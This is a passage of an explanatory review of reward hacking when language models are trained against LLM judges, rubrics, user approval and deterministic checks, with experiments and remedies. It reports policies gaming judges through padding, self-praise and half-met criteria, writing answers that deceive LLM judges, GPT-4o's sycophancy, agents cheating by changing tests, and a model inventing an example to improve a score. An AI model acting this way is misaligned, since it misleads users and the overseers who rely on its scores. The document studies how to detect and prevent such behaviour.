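A judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and only the noise cancels out over many drafts. Training uses only the total, so it makes every feature of high-scoring drafts more common, whether the feature improved the draft or merely appealed to the judge.

Ye and Benton show that, under simplifying assumptions, a training step changes average quality in proportion to the covariance between quality and the reward. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, here among drafts written for the same request. The same reasoning applies to bias. Leaving out noise:

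change in quality ∝ variance of quality + covariance of quality and bias

change in bias ∝ variance of bias + covariance of quality and bias

Suppose a judge of tidal power articles likes length, and padding makes the articles slightly worse, so the covariance is negative.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 9 | 1 |
| Variance of bias | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance | −1.5 | −1.5 |
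| Change in quality | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| Change in bias | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Change in the judge's score | +10 | +2 |

Early in training, some drafts give the cost of the electricity and others don't, so training can use large differences in quality. Once nearly every draft gives the cost, those differences are small, but any draft can still be made longer. The judge's score rises in both columns, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice when quality starts to fall.

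Wang, Hao and colleagues reproduced this by planting biases in a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a bonus for one feature in each run: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a certain layout. In six of eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus after 68 to 478 steps, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

The policy exploited a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in successful answers, as the covariance term predicts. On instruction-following tasks, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was much less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478.

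On HealthBench, the set of health conversations, the model scored 42.8 before the training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The score without the bonus also came from an LLM judge, which presumably has its own biases, so the experiment shows how a policy exploits a known bias but can't reveal unknown ones.

### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

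A rubric score can rise without any gain in quality if the judge credits criteria the answer doesn't meet or the rubric omits something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one copy of the model was trained on scores from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another on scores from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed with it on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria.

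To detect misapplied criteria, the researchers checked the policy every 25 steps and found the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the last check. They calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

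With the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new medical credit at the end of training was for things the panel couldn't find in the answers. These figures are conservative, because credit counted as deserved if even one panel member agreed with it. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

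A language model sorted the 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a compound requirement. For example, a criterion might require both the cost of tidal power and the year of the estimate, when the article gave only the cost. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state or didn't support. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that only matched the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but in almost the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should therefore help with either judge.

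The other test concerned what the rubrics left out. The panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Removing the rubric must therefore have reversed the panel's preference on at least 64% of questions.

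The panel's ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what training had changed.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the second group they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric writer can list the facts that an article on tidal power should include, but not every false or irrelevant sentence it might contain.

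This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding faults. They did find that a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in the medical run and from 1.65 to 0.31 in the science run.

The conclusion that the trained policy was worse depends on trusting the overall preferences of three language models over the rubric scores that the same models gave. The panel agrees with medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as the experts agree with one another. The researchers didn't report a similar check for overall preferences, and a doctor might well prefer the more complete answer. The rise in false claims is harder to explain as a difference in taste. Each condition had only one training run.

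### Short stories and research plans

Tasks such as fiction can't be graded against a list of facts, so the judge's taste matters more. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for human experts. Training directly on these stand-in experts' scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve.

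Few developers could afford that many expert gradings, so the researchers built a cheap judge from the same model as the policy and gave it the expert's grading instructions. When they trained the policy against this judge, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at its best checkpoint, the policy achieved only 8% of the possible gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points).

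The researchers then tried to improve the cheap judge by either giving it a rubric or training it on the expert's written gradings. In both cases, they collected new gradings and updated the judge as the policy changed.

| Judge used in training | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap judge with rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
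| Cheap judge trained on a few thousand gradings at the start | About 80% | 100% |
| Cheap judge trained on the largest number of gradings | 100% | 100% |

Opus wrote the rubrics after seeing stories or plans alongside grades from both itself and the cheap judge. The rubrics helped with stories, but nearly all of the gain came before the first update. For plans, they did no better than the original instructions.

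Some judges with later rubrics still agreed reasonably well with Opus on the current drafts, but training on their scores lowered the scores Opus gave. Agreement also declined as training continued, because the policy moved towards drafts that the judge overrated. A judge's initial correlation with experts is therefore a poor guide to how long it will remain useful.

Written feedback made the judge much more robust. When the researchers trained it only to predict Opus's scores, with as many gradings as in the last row of the table, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every update. When they trained the judge only on the written feedback, the policy still achieved about 80% of the possible gain for stories, as much as when the judge learned from both feedback and scores.

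A score of 60 doesn't show whether the dialogue or the ending was at fault, so the judge may learn to predict scores from features that merely correlate with them. Comments give it reasons that still apply when the policy's style changes. The result suggests that an editor with limited time would do better to write comments than to score more drafts. Her comments may be less useful than Opus's, though, because Opus writes a long, methodical critique each time. The researchers also ran each method only once or twice.

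### Changing the judge

Training with the same rubrics but different judges can produce quite different models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used the medical and science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues to train a separate version of Qwen3-4B-Base with each of five judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained versions scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst trained versions was about as large as the worst version's gain over the untrained model. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

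Training against a judge made answers much longer in every case where the effect on length was reported. The table comes from a test on 1,000 health conversations. The test cut off answers at about 4,000 characters or a little more.

| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers of at least 4,000 characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 4% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% | 0.310 |
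| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% | 0.208 |

In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained against the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the longest answers. The length limit cut off nearly all of them, and the policy scored lower than the untrained model. With a much higher limit, it scored 0.322. Training against a judge that applies a rubric accurately can therefore still make a policy write very long answers if the rubric doesn't penalise length.

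With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average answer to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. The limit gave shorter answers an advantage, but the result suggests that most of the extra text added little for the reader.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues next tried to combine two judges. A model trained with Gemini as the only judge scored 0.296 on HealthBench, and one trained with only DeepSeek scored 0.338. Training on the average of the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone. Averaging can reduce independent errors, but it also mixes the better judge's verdicts with the weaker one's.

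Ignoring the answers on which the judges disagreed strongly worked better. The researchers gave each disputed answer the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so its advantage was zero and it had no effect on training. This removed about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347.

The researchers' best result, 0.364, came from using DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges. Both models output a probability for each possible rating, and the researchers gave more weight to the judge whose probabilities were less spread out. Weighting alone gave 0.330, lower than either judge's own result, so it helped only when the disputed answers were also removed.

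The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a test of different thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek, removing 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while removing 2%, 9% and 14% lowered it to 0.273, 0.301 and 0.251 respectively. It is odd that removing 2% hurt when removing 5% helped, and chance differences between training runs may explain some of this. The researchers also chose the 5% setting using conversations from the same benchmark on which they reported their results.

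GPT-4o-mini both served as a training judge and graded the HealthBench answers. When a model from another company regraded them, the combined method still came first. On GPQA-Diamond, where answers are graded against a key instead of by a judge, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.

Removing answers that two judges disagree about can't correct a bias they share. If both like long answers, they will both score a padded one highly, and it will stay in training with a high reward. Disagreement also doesn't always mean the reward is unreliable, since one judge may have noticed dangerous advice that the other missed.

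Developers can also use judges that write out their reasoning before they decide. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. The researchers trained smaller judges on that model's preference labels, and some of these judges reasoned before deciding. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges readily learned to exploit them. Policies trained with the reasoning judges appeared to succeed, because they got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B itself.

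On closer inspection, those policies had learned to write answers that deceive LLM judges. The answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses a different LLM judge. A second judge is therefore better at exposing a problem than at ruling one out. When the panel rejected what GPT-4o-mini had credited, that was good evidence of exploitation. If the panel had agreed, it could have meant either that the policy had improved or that it had found something that deceives all four models.

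### When users approve

Users can also reward the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version gave sycophantic responses that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

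The GPT-4o update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, according to an OpenAI passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. OpenAI also said that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

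A new reward can do harm without replacing the old one. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than an honest one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on predicted approval. If approval has a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, flattery pays when:

3w > 2(1 − w), or w > 0.4

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.35 leaves the honest answer ahead, but raising it again to 0.45 puts the flattering one ahead. Several small changes could therefore each look harmless but together reverse the policy's behaviour. OpenAI similarly said that its changes had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the flattery in combination. Those changes also involved memory and fresher data, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

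People can approve of an answer before it proves harmful. Someone who asks whether to quit their job tonight may give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up and regret following it a month later, but the thumbs-up still counts in favour of the bad advice.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. A test of what users like will favour a flattering version if users like flattery, however many people take part.

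### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step and scored every draft in a group on the same remaining criteria. On average, this doesn't change which drafts training favours, but it adds noise to the reward, mostly for drafts whose lead depends on a single criterion.

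Suppose each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being left out. If a draft's 1-point lead comes from one criterion, the draft keeps either the whole lead or none of it, so the lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lead comes from ten criteria worth 0.1 each, the standard deviation is 0.16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

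GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the measure of true quality. With the full rubric, Claude's medical score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The science score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. The table compares the peaks with the average scores over steps 400 to 600.

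| | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half of the criteria left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Rubric Dropout slowed the decline but barely raised the peak scores. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have produced a policy that scored 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. The method is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is. The comparison used one run per condition.

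Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current drafts, much as Yazdani and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. The medical score late in training was 27.0%, slightly worse than with the ordinary rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that the criteria given more weight are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

*Early stopping* means ending training when quality peaks, which requires a measure of quality other than the training judge's score. Yang, Guo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this, but only every 20 steps because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Ye and Benton checked about 100 expert gradings at a time, and found that the timing of the peak could vary a good deal between runs and that the damage from training past it was hard to undo.

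Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities grew closer as the policy absorbed the rubric. In the runs with the weak judge, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

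That signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, both the signal and the panel's rubric score kept improving until near the end, although the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. Early stopping also only preserves what training has gained. Ye and Benton's 8% for stories was the result at the best checkpoint.

Gaps in a rubric are easier to fix before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write answers that meet every criterion but contain a serious fault. For example, if a rubric's only criterion is naming the capital of France, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. Once a separate check confirms the fault, the system revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

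The repaired rubrics correctly identified the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best existing method. They had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so the gain came from better wording and coverage. When used as a reward to train three small language models, they gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

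The repaired rubrics' advantage over other rubrics was sometimes small. They raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics gave 42.4% and the best alternative 42.2%. GPT-4.1 judged these tests. Because the tests compared finished policies, they don't show whether repaired rubrics delay the point at which quality starts to fall. A language model also had to confirm each fault, so the rubric would still miss any fault that the model can't recognise.

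Fresh expert labels produced the largest gains. In Ye and Benton's story experiment, reaching about 80% of the possible gain took up to 20 times fewer gradings than training directly on the expert's scores. Based on their other ratios, that is roughly 7,500 stories. At ten minutes a story, grading them would take a human expert about 1,250 hours and cost around $130,000 at Mercor's average rate. Written comments would take longer.

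Developers can't collect all these labels in advance, because the later ones must be for drafts the policy writes during training. The results also don't show that human experts would see the same improvement, because Opus both supplied the labels and scored the final stories. A judge that had copied Opus's biases along with its good judgement would have looked just as successful.

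## How reliable are deterministic checks, and how are they combined with judgement?

Policies learn to exploit judges, so developers have good reason to use a program for any question a program can settle. For example, a program that compares each quotation in an article on tidal power with its source always gives the same result for the same text. It uses almost no compute, and flattering language in the article doesn't affect the result.

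A deterministic check is reliable only for the rule it tests. A program that requires every quotation to match its source character for character will reject an accurate quotation if the writer has changed the source's straight apostrophes to curly ones. It will also accept the words "tidal power is cheap" from a report whose full sentence is "Nobody now believes that tidal power is cheap". It will make both mistakes every time, so a policy can learn to exploit them.

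### Correct work that fails

Even in mathematics, a deterministic check can reject a right answer, because the program has to recognise it in whatever form the policy writes it, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 50% for one half. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that common rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and that the problem grew as models became stronger. A language model used as the checker recognised more of the correct answers, but policies learned during training to produce patterns that it wrongly accepted.

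According to the earlier calculation of error rates, rejecting some good answers usually only slows learning, unless those answers share a style that the policy then learns to avoid.

Tests of code fail in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. To solve one, a model must change the code so that certain tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

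That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, because models rarely pass tests that reject correct solutions. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people screened every problem before its release, but they missed these faults.

Li and colleagues have a language model write tests for other models, along with a reference solution. The solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on the tests before any other model attempts the problem. An editor could test her own checks in a similar way, by running them on published articles she admires. If a check fails many of them, it is probably too strict. To find checks that are too lenient, she would also need some articles with deliberate faults.

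### Bad work that passes

Essay-grading software has long had the opposite problem. These programs measure features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure, and combine them using weights fitted to human graders' marks. Such features tend to accompany good writing in ordinary student essays, but not when a writer aims for the features themselves.

For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited experts to write essays to fool e-rater, a grading program from the Educational Testing Service. One expert wrote a few paragraphs and repeated them 37 times, and e-rater gave the result its top mark. In 2014, the writing teacher Les Perelman and some students built BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense from up to three keywords. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that a commercial grading program gave BABEL's essay on privacy 5.4 out of 6.

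A policy that can run programs may cheat by changing the test. Li and colleagues measured how well language models find cheating in the long work records of AI research agents. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the commands used to cheat on average, and about 70% of the commands it flagged had been used to cheat. A policy that only writes articles has no access to the scoring program, so it can cheat only through the text.

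### What a program can measure in prose

People often call poor machine-made writing *slop*. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term, then looked for a way to measure each quality the experts named.

Programs can count repeated words and sentence patterns, measure the length of passages and sentences, and calculate the share of words that appear on a list of subjective terms. Readability formulas estimate how complex the vocabulary is. Programs can also measure information density, although one of these measures relies on a language model's estimate of how predictable each word is.

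But the researchers relied on people to judge relevance, which nine of the experts mentioned, and factual accuracy, which seven mentioned. They also relied mostly on people for coherence, which six mentioned. Standard text measures failed to capture annotators' preferences on relevance, coherence and fluency, and capable reasoning models failed to identify slop reliably.

A program that looks for particular faults has a more stable target than one that predicts an overall verdict, such as whether a text is slop. Three professional copy editors read the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers and said whether each was slop. Kappa between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, about what chance would give. They agreed much better on which passages had faults. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages that editors highlighted overlapped with a colleague's.

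Longer documents give deterministic checks more to count. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciSlopBench, which pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar topics. It uses six measures to detect weak connections between the parts of a paper. The last column shows how often each measure gave the AI paper the worse score, with ties counting as half.

| Measure | What it counts | How it works | Accuracy |
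|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to | Rule | 90.5% |
| Figure exposition | Material in the method diagram that doesn't show the method | Vision model, then mostly rules | 80.9% |
| Citation isolation | Citing sentences that connect a work to no other work | Rule | 79.3% |
| Evidence gap | Papers with a table of results but no concrete example | Rule | 76.4% |
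| Macro redundancy | Sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section | Rule | 72.3% |
| Argument graph | Claims that come before the sentence supporting them | Two language models | 58.6% |
| All six combined | | | 85.9% |

Four of the six measures are rules that need no model, and one of these rules does better alone than all six measures together. The best detector of machine-written text in the comparison reached 68.7%, and the best automatic reviewer reached 68.5%. Oh and colleagues ran the models behind the other two measures at settings that make their output nearly repeatable, but those scores still depend on how a model interprets the paper.

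Picking out the AI paper isn't the same as measuring quality. Leading venues had accepted every human paper in the set, while the AI papers included 199 that a conference for AI-written research had rejected. Some of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the papers rather than from who wrote them. The researchers also read the human papers from their original source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the AI papers from PDFs, and any cross-reference lost in the reconstruction would count against the AI paper.

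A set of 1,177 human-written submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference, provides better evidence of a link between the measures and quality. The probability of AI authorship estimated from the measures fell from 26% to 12% as reviewers' ratings rose from 2 to 9. In every year from 2017 to 2025, rejected papers tended to look more AI-like than accepted ones.

The rules are still crude. A sentence that cites two works passes the isolation test even if it doesn't explain how they relate, while a careful sentence about one study's findings counts as isolated. A writer who understood the rule could raise the score by adding a second citation to every sentence.

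### What happens when a model works on the measures

Oh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of the faults in each AI paper, with their locations and instructions for fixing them. The model revised each paper in three rounds. The researchers told it not to invent experiments, numbers or citations, and did not show it the scoring formulas. The table shows how far the papers' average scores were from the human average. A positive number means more slop.

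| Measure | Original AI papers | After fixing the listed faults | After fixing with a review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro redundancy | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Cross-section references | +0.20 | −0.66 | +0.08 |
| Citation isolation | +0.29 | −0.41 | +0.09 |
| Evidence gap | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| Total distance, all six measures | 1.78 | 2.31 | 0.52 |

A program that rewarded only lower slop scores would have counted the results in the middle column as a success. But the revised papers scored far better than human papers on three measures, which is a reason for suspicion.

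In one paper, the model removed a repeated sentence along with four citations that credited earlier work. In another, it filled the conclusion with pointers to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which told readers only where to look. A third paper had no concrete example, so the model invented one about a falling rubber ball. Nothing like it appeared in the manuscript or the project's records, but the paper's evidence-gap score still improved from 1 to 0.

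Nobody had trained the model to raise these scores. Using them as a reward would push a policy more strongly in the same direction and give it many more attempts.

The last column of the table comes from a system that combines checks with judgement. Programs and models locate the faults, and one language model edits the paper. A second language model then compares each change with the original manuscript, the experiment's results and the code, and reverses any change they don't support. Finally, a program tests whether the new version has lost a number, added or removed a cited work, referred to something that doesn't exist, or changed in length by more than about a quarter.

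Part of the improvement depends on the scoring, which counted a paper that admitted having no example as only half a gap, and on the system's ability to edit images, which the simpler methods lacked. Without the measures for examples and figures, the remaining distance was still 59% smaller than with the best general-purpose revision method.

The review step mainly protected the papers' content, which the slop scores didn't measure. Without review, the papers ended closer to the human average (a distance of 0.11 instead of 0.17), so a developer who looked only at the slop scores would have chosen that version. But 23% of its revision rounds broke one of the program's rules about preserving content, while none did with the full system.

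### People, judges and programs compared

Where a reliable check exists, replacing it with a judge can make results worse. Li and colleagues created conversations about programming tasks to train a small model. They kept those that a weak model mostly failed and a strong one mostly solved, running the code to check the solutions. This raised the trained model's average score on three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When an LLM judge compared the solutions with the known answer instead, the score reached only 25.0. The judge was used to select training tasks rather than to reward answers, so the result shows how much a judge's mistakes can matter even before training begins.

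For most qualities of prose, no such check exists. The table below compares the alternatives. The cost of human judgement comes from Shaib and colleagues' pilot study, in which copy editors earned $35 to $45 an hour and took 10 to 15 minutes per article. They highlighted individual faults, so giving each article a single mark would cost less. The judge's cost comes from Rao and Callison-Burch's training run, and its repeatability comes from the tests on research follow-ups described earlier.

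| | Human raters | LLM judges with rubrics | Deterministic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Varies widely, with most kappas for quality between about 0.2 and 0.7 | Four gradings gave the same overall grade in 58% of cases for one model and 87% for another | Complete, on the same text |
| Validity for quality | Good when raters resemble the intended readers | Better for concrete points than for insight or style | Depends on how closely the rule follows quality |
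| Cost | About $6 to $11 for an article of 870 words | About a tenth of a cent for one answer | Close to zero after someone writes the program |
| Coverage | Anything a reader notices, but in few drafts | Qualities that someone can describe, in every draft | Features that a program can count or match, in every draft |
| Typical exploitation | Flattery and answers that please at first reading | Length, self-praise and half-met criteria | Deleted content, pointless references and other ways to satisfy only the wording of a rule |

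For most articles, developers will want to combine programs and judges.

### Sums, gates and multipliers

Suppose c is a draft's score on the checks and q is the judge's score, both between 0 and 1. A *weighted sum* gives the checks a weight w and the judge the rest:

r = w × c + (1 − w) × q

A *gate* gives a draft the judge's score only if it passes every required check, and otherwise gives it zero. A *multiplier* reduces the judge's score in proportion to the result of the checks:

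r = c × q

Draft A of the tidal power article passes every check, and the judge gives it 0.70. Draft B is livelier and the judge gives it 0.95, but it contains an invented quotation and scores 0.5 on the checks. The checks have a weight of 0.3.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the checks | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Judge's score | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | 0.79 | 0.815 |
| Gate | 0.70 | 0 |
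| Multiplier | 0.70 | 0.475 |

With the weighted sum, B wins, so training makes invented quotations more likely. A leads by 0.5 on the checks and trails by 0.25 with the judge, so it wins only if 0.5w > 0.25(1 − w), where w is the weight on the checks. That requires w to be above one third. Even then, a draft with a smaller deduction on the checks could win if its judge score were high enough, and no weight below 1 rules this out.

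The weights can also be misleading, because only score differences within a group of drafts affect training. Suppose the drafts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the checks and 0.05 from the judge. With weights of 0.3 for the checks and 0.7 for the judge, the checks contribute a spread of 0.075 and the judge only 0.035, so the checks have more influence on training despite their lower weight.

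Adding the check and judgement scores together works better when readers would accept a loss on one for a gain on the other. For example, they may accept a slightly weaker set of links in exchange for a much clearer explanation. Few editors would accept an invented quotation for the same gain, so a gate, which withholds the reward when a check fails, is more suitable there.

Li and colleagues used a gate when they trained models to repair software. The reward was the share of failing tests that a change fixed, but it was zero if the change broke anything that had worked before.

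When a check is used as a gate, a single false alarm reduces a good draft's reward to zero. Suppose an article must pass ten such checks, and each wrongly fails 2% of good drafts. If these errors are independent, about 18% of good drafts get zero. A gate should therefore use only checks that rarely reject acceptable work, which would rule out the quotation check until someone fixed the curly-apostrophe problem.

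Strict gates can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short biographies and counted a biography as correct only if every factual claim in it was right. After training, their larger model's eight-sentence biographies averaged about 24 correct claims and 3 wrong ones. If each of the 27 claims independently had an 89% chance of being right, only about 4% of biographies would be free of errors. A group of eight in group-relative training would then contain no correct biography 72% of the time, so all eight would get zero reward.

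Wu and colleagues avoided checking every claim in a generated biography by training a second model, the critic, to find the claim most likely to be wrong. An outside tool, FactScore, then checked that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim was wrong, the critic got 1 and the writer got 0. If it was right, the rewards were reversed. With a perfect critic, the writer is rewarded only when every claim is right. An imperfect critic lets some flawed biographies pass, so the rewards vary more and give the writer something to learn from.

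| Method, for eight-sentence biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses the claim | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's main advantage over checking everything was that it required less checking. The difference in accuracy was small, and the critic's biographies contained slightly fewer correct claims. Both methods were far more accurate than the reward model. FactScore also scored the final biographies, which favours the methods that used it in training. It relies partly on a language model to read the evidence, so it isn't strictly deterministic, but it measures something much narrower than whether a biography is good.

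### A penalty for length

Length suits a multiplier, because an article a little over its limit is worse but not worthless. In Li and colleagues' rubric scoring, a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 10 and a program takes the weighted average. The program then counts the words and multiplies:

final score = weighted average of the criteria × length penalty

The penalty equals 1 if the text has 88% to 115% of the length of the human original. Outside that band, it falls quadratically to zero over a further 20%. The paper's appendix describes the curve in these words without an equation. If d is the distance outside the band as a share of the target length, one formula that fits is:

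length penalty = 1 − (d / 0.20)², and never below 0

For a target of 3,000 words, an article gets full credit between 2,640 and 3,450 words and none below 2,040 or above 4,050. An article of 3,750 words exceeds the full-credit band by 10% of the target (d = 0.10), which reduces a judged score of 8.0 to 6.0. The formula (1 − d / 0.20)² also falls quadratically to zero, but it is much stricter and would reduce the 8.0 to 2.0. Anyone copying the method should therefore choose which curve to use.

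Unlike a fixed deduction, a multiplier takes more points from a good draft than from a bad one. It also gives nothing to a worthless article of the right length, whereas a weighted sum would reward that article for passing the check. In Li and colleagues' experiments, strong models met length limits but spent much of their reasoning on counting words.

### An experiment with checked and judged rewards

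Li and colleagues also combined a rubric with a program's measurements when they trained a model to continue novels. The program measured 12 features of each passage, including paragraphs, sentence length, punctuation and the share of dialogue. A feature scored 1 if it was within one standard deviation of its value in the author's continuation. Beyond that, the score fell linearly to a fixed minimum at four standard deviations. The reward was the judge's rubric score multiplied by the average of the 12 feature scores.

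| | Human authors | Before training | Trained on the judge alone | Trained on judge and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Average score on the 12 features | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

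Training on the judge alone doubled sentence length, to well above the human average. The rubric score still rose, so the judge didn't penalise the longer sentences. Adding the program brought most of the distorted features back towards their values in human writing, and the rubric score stayed the same.

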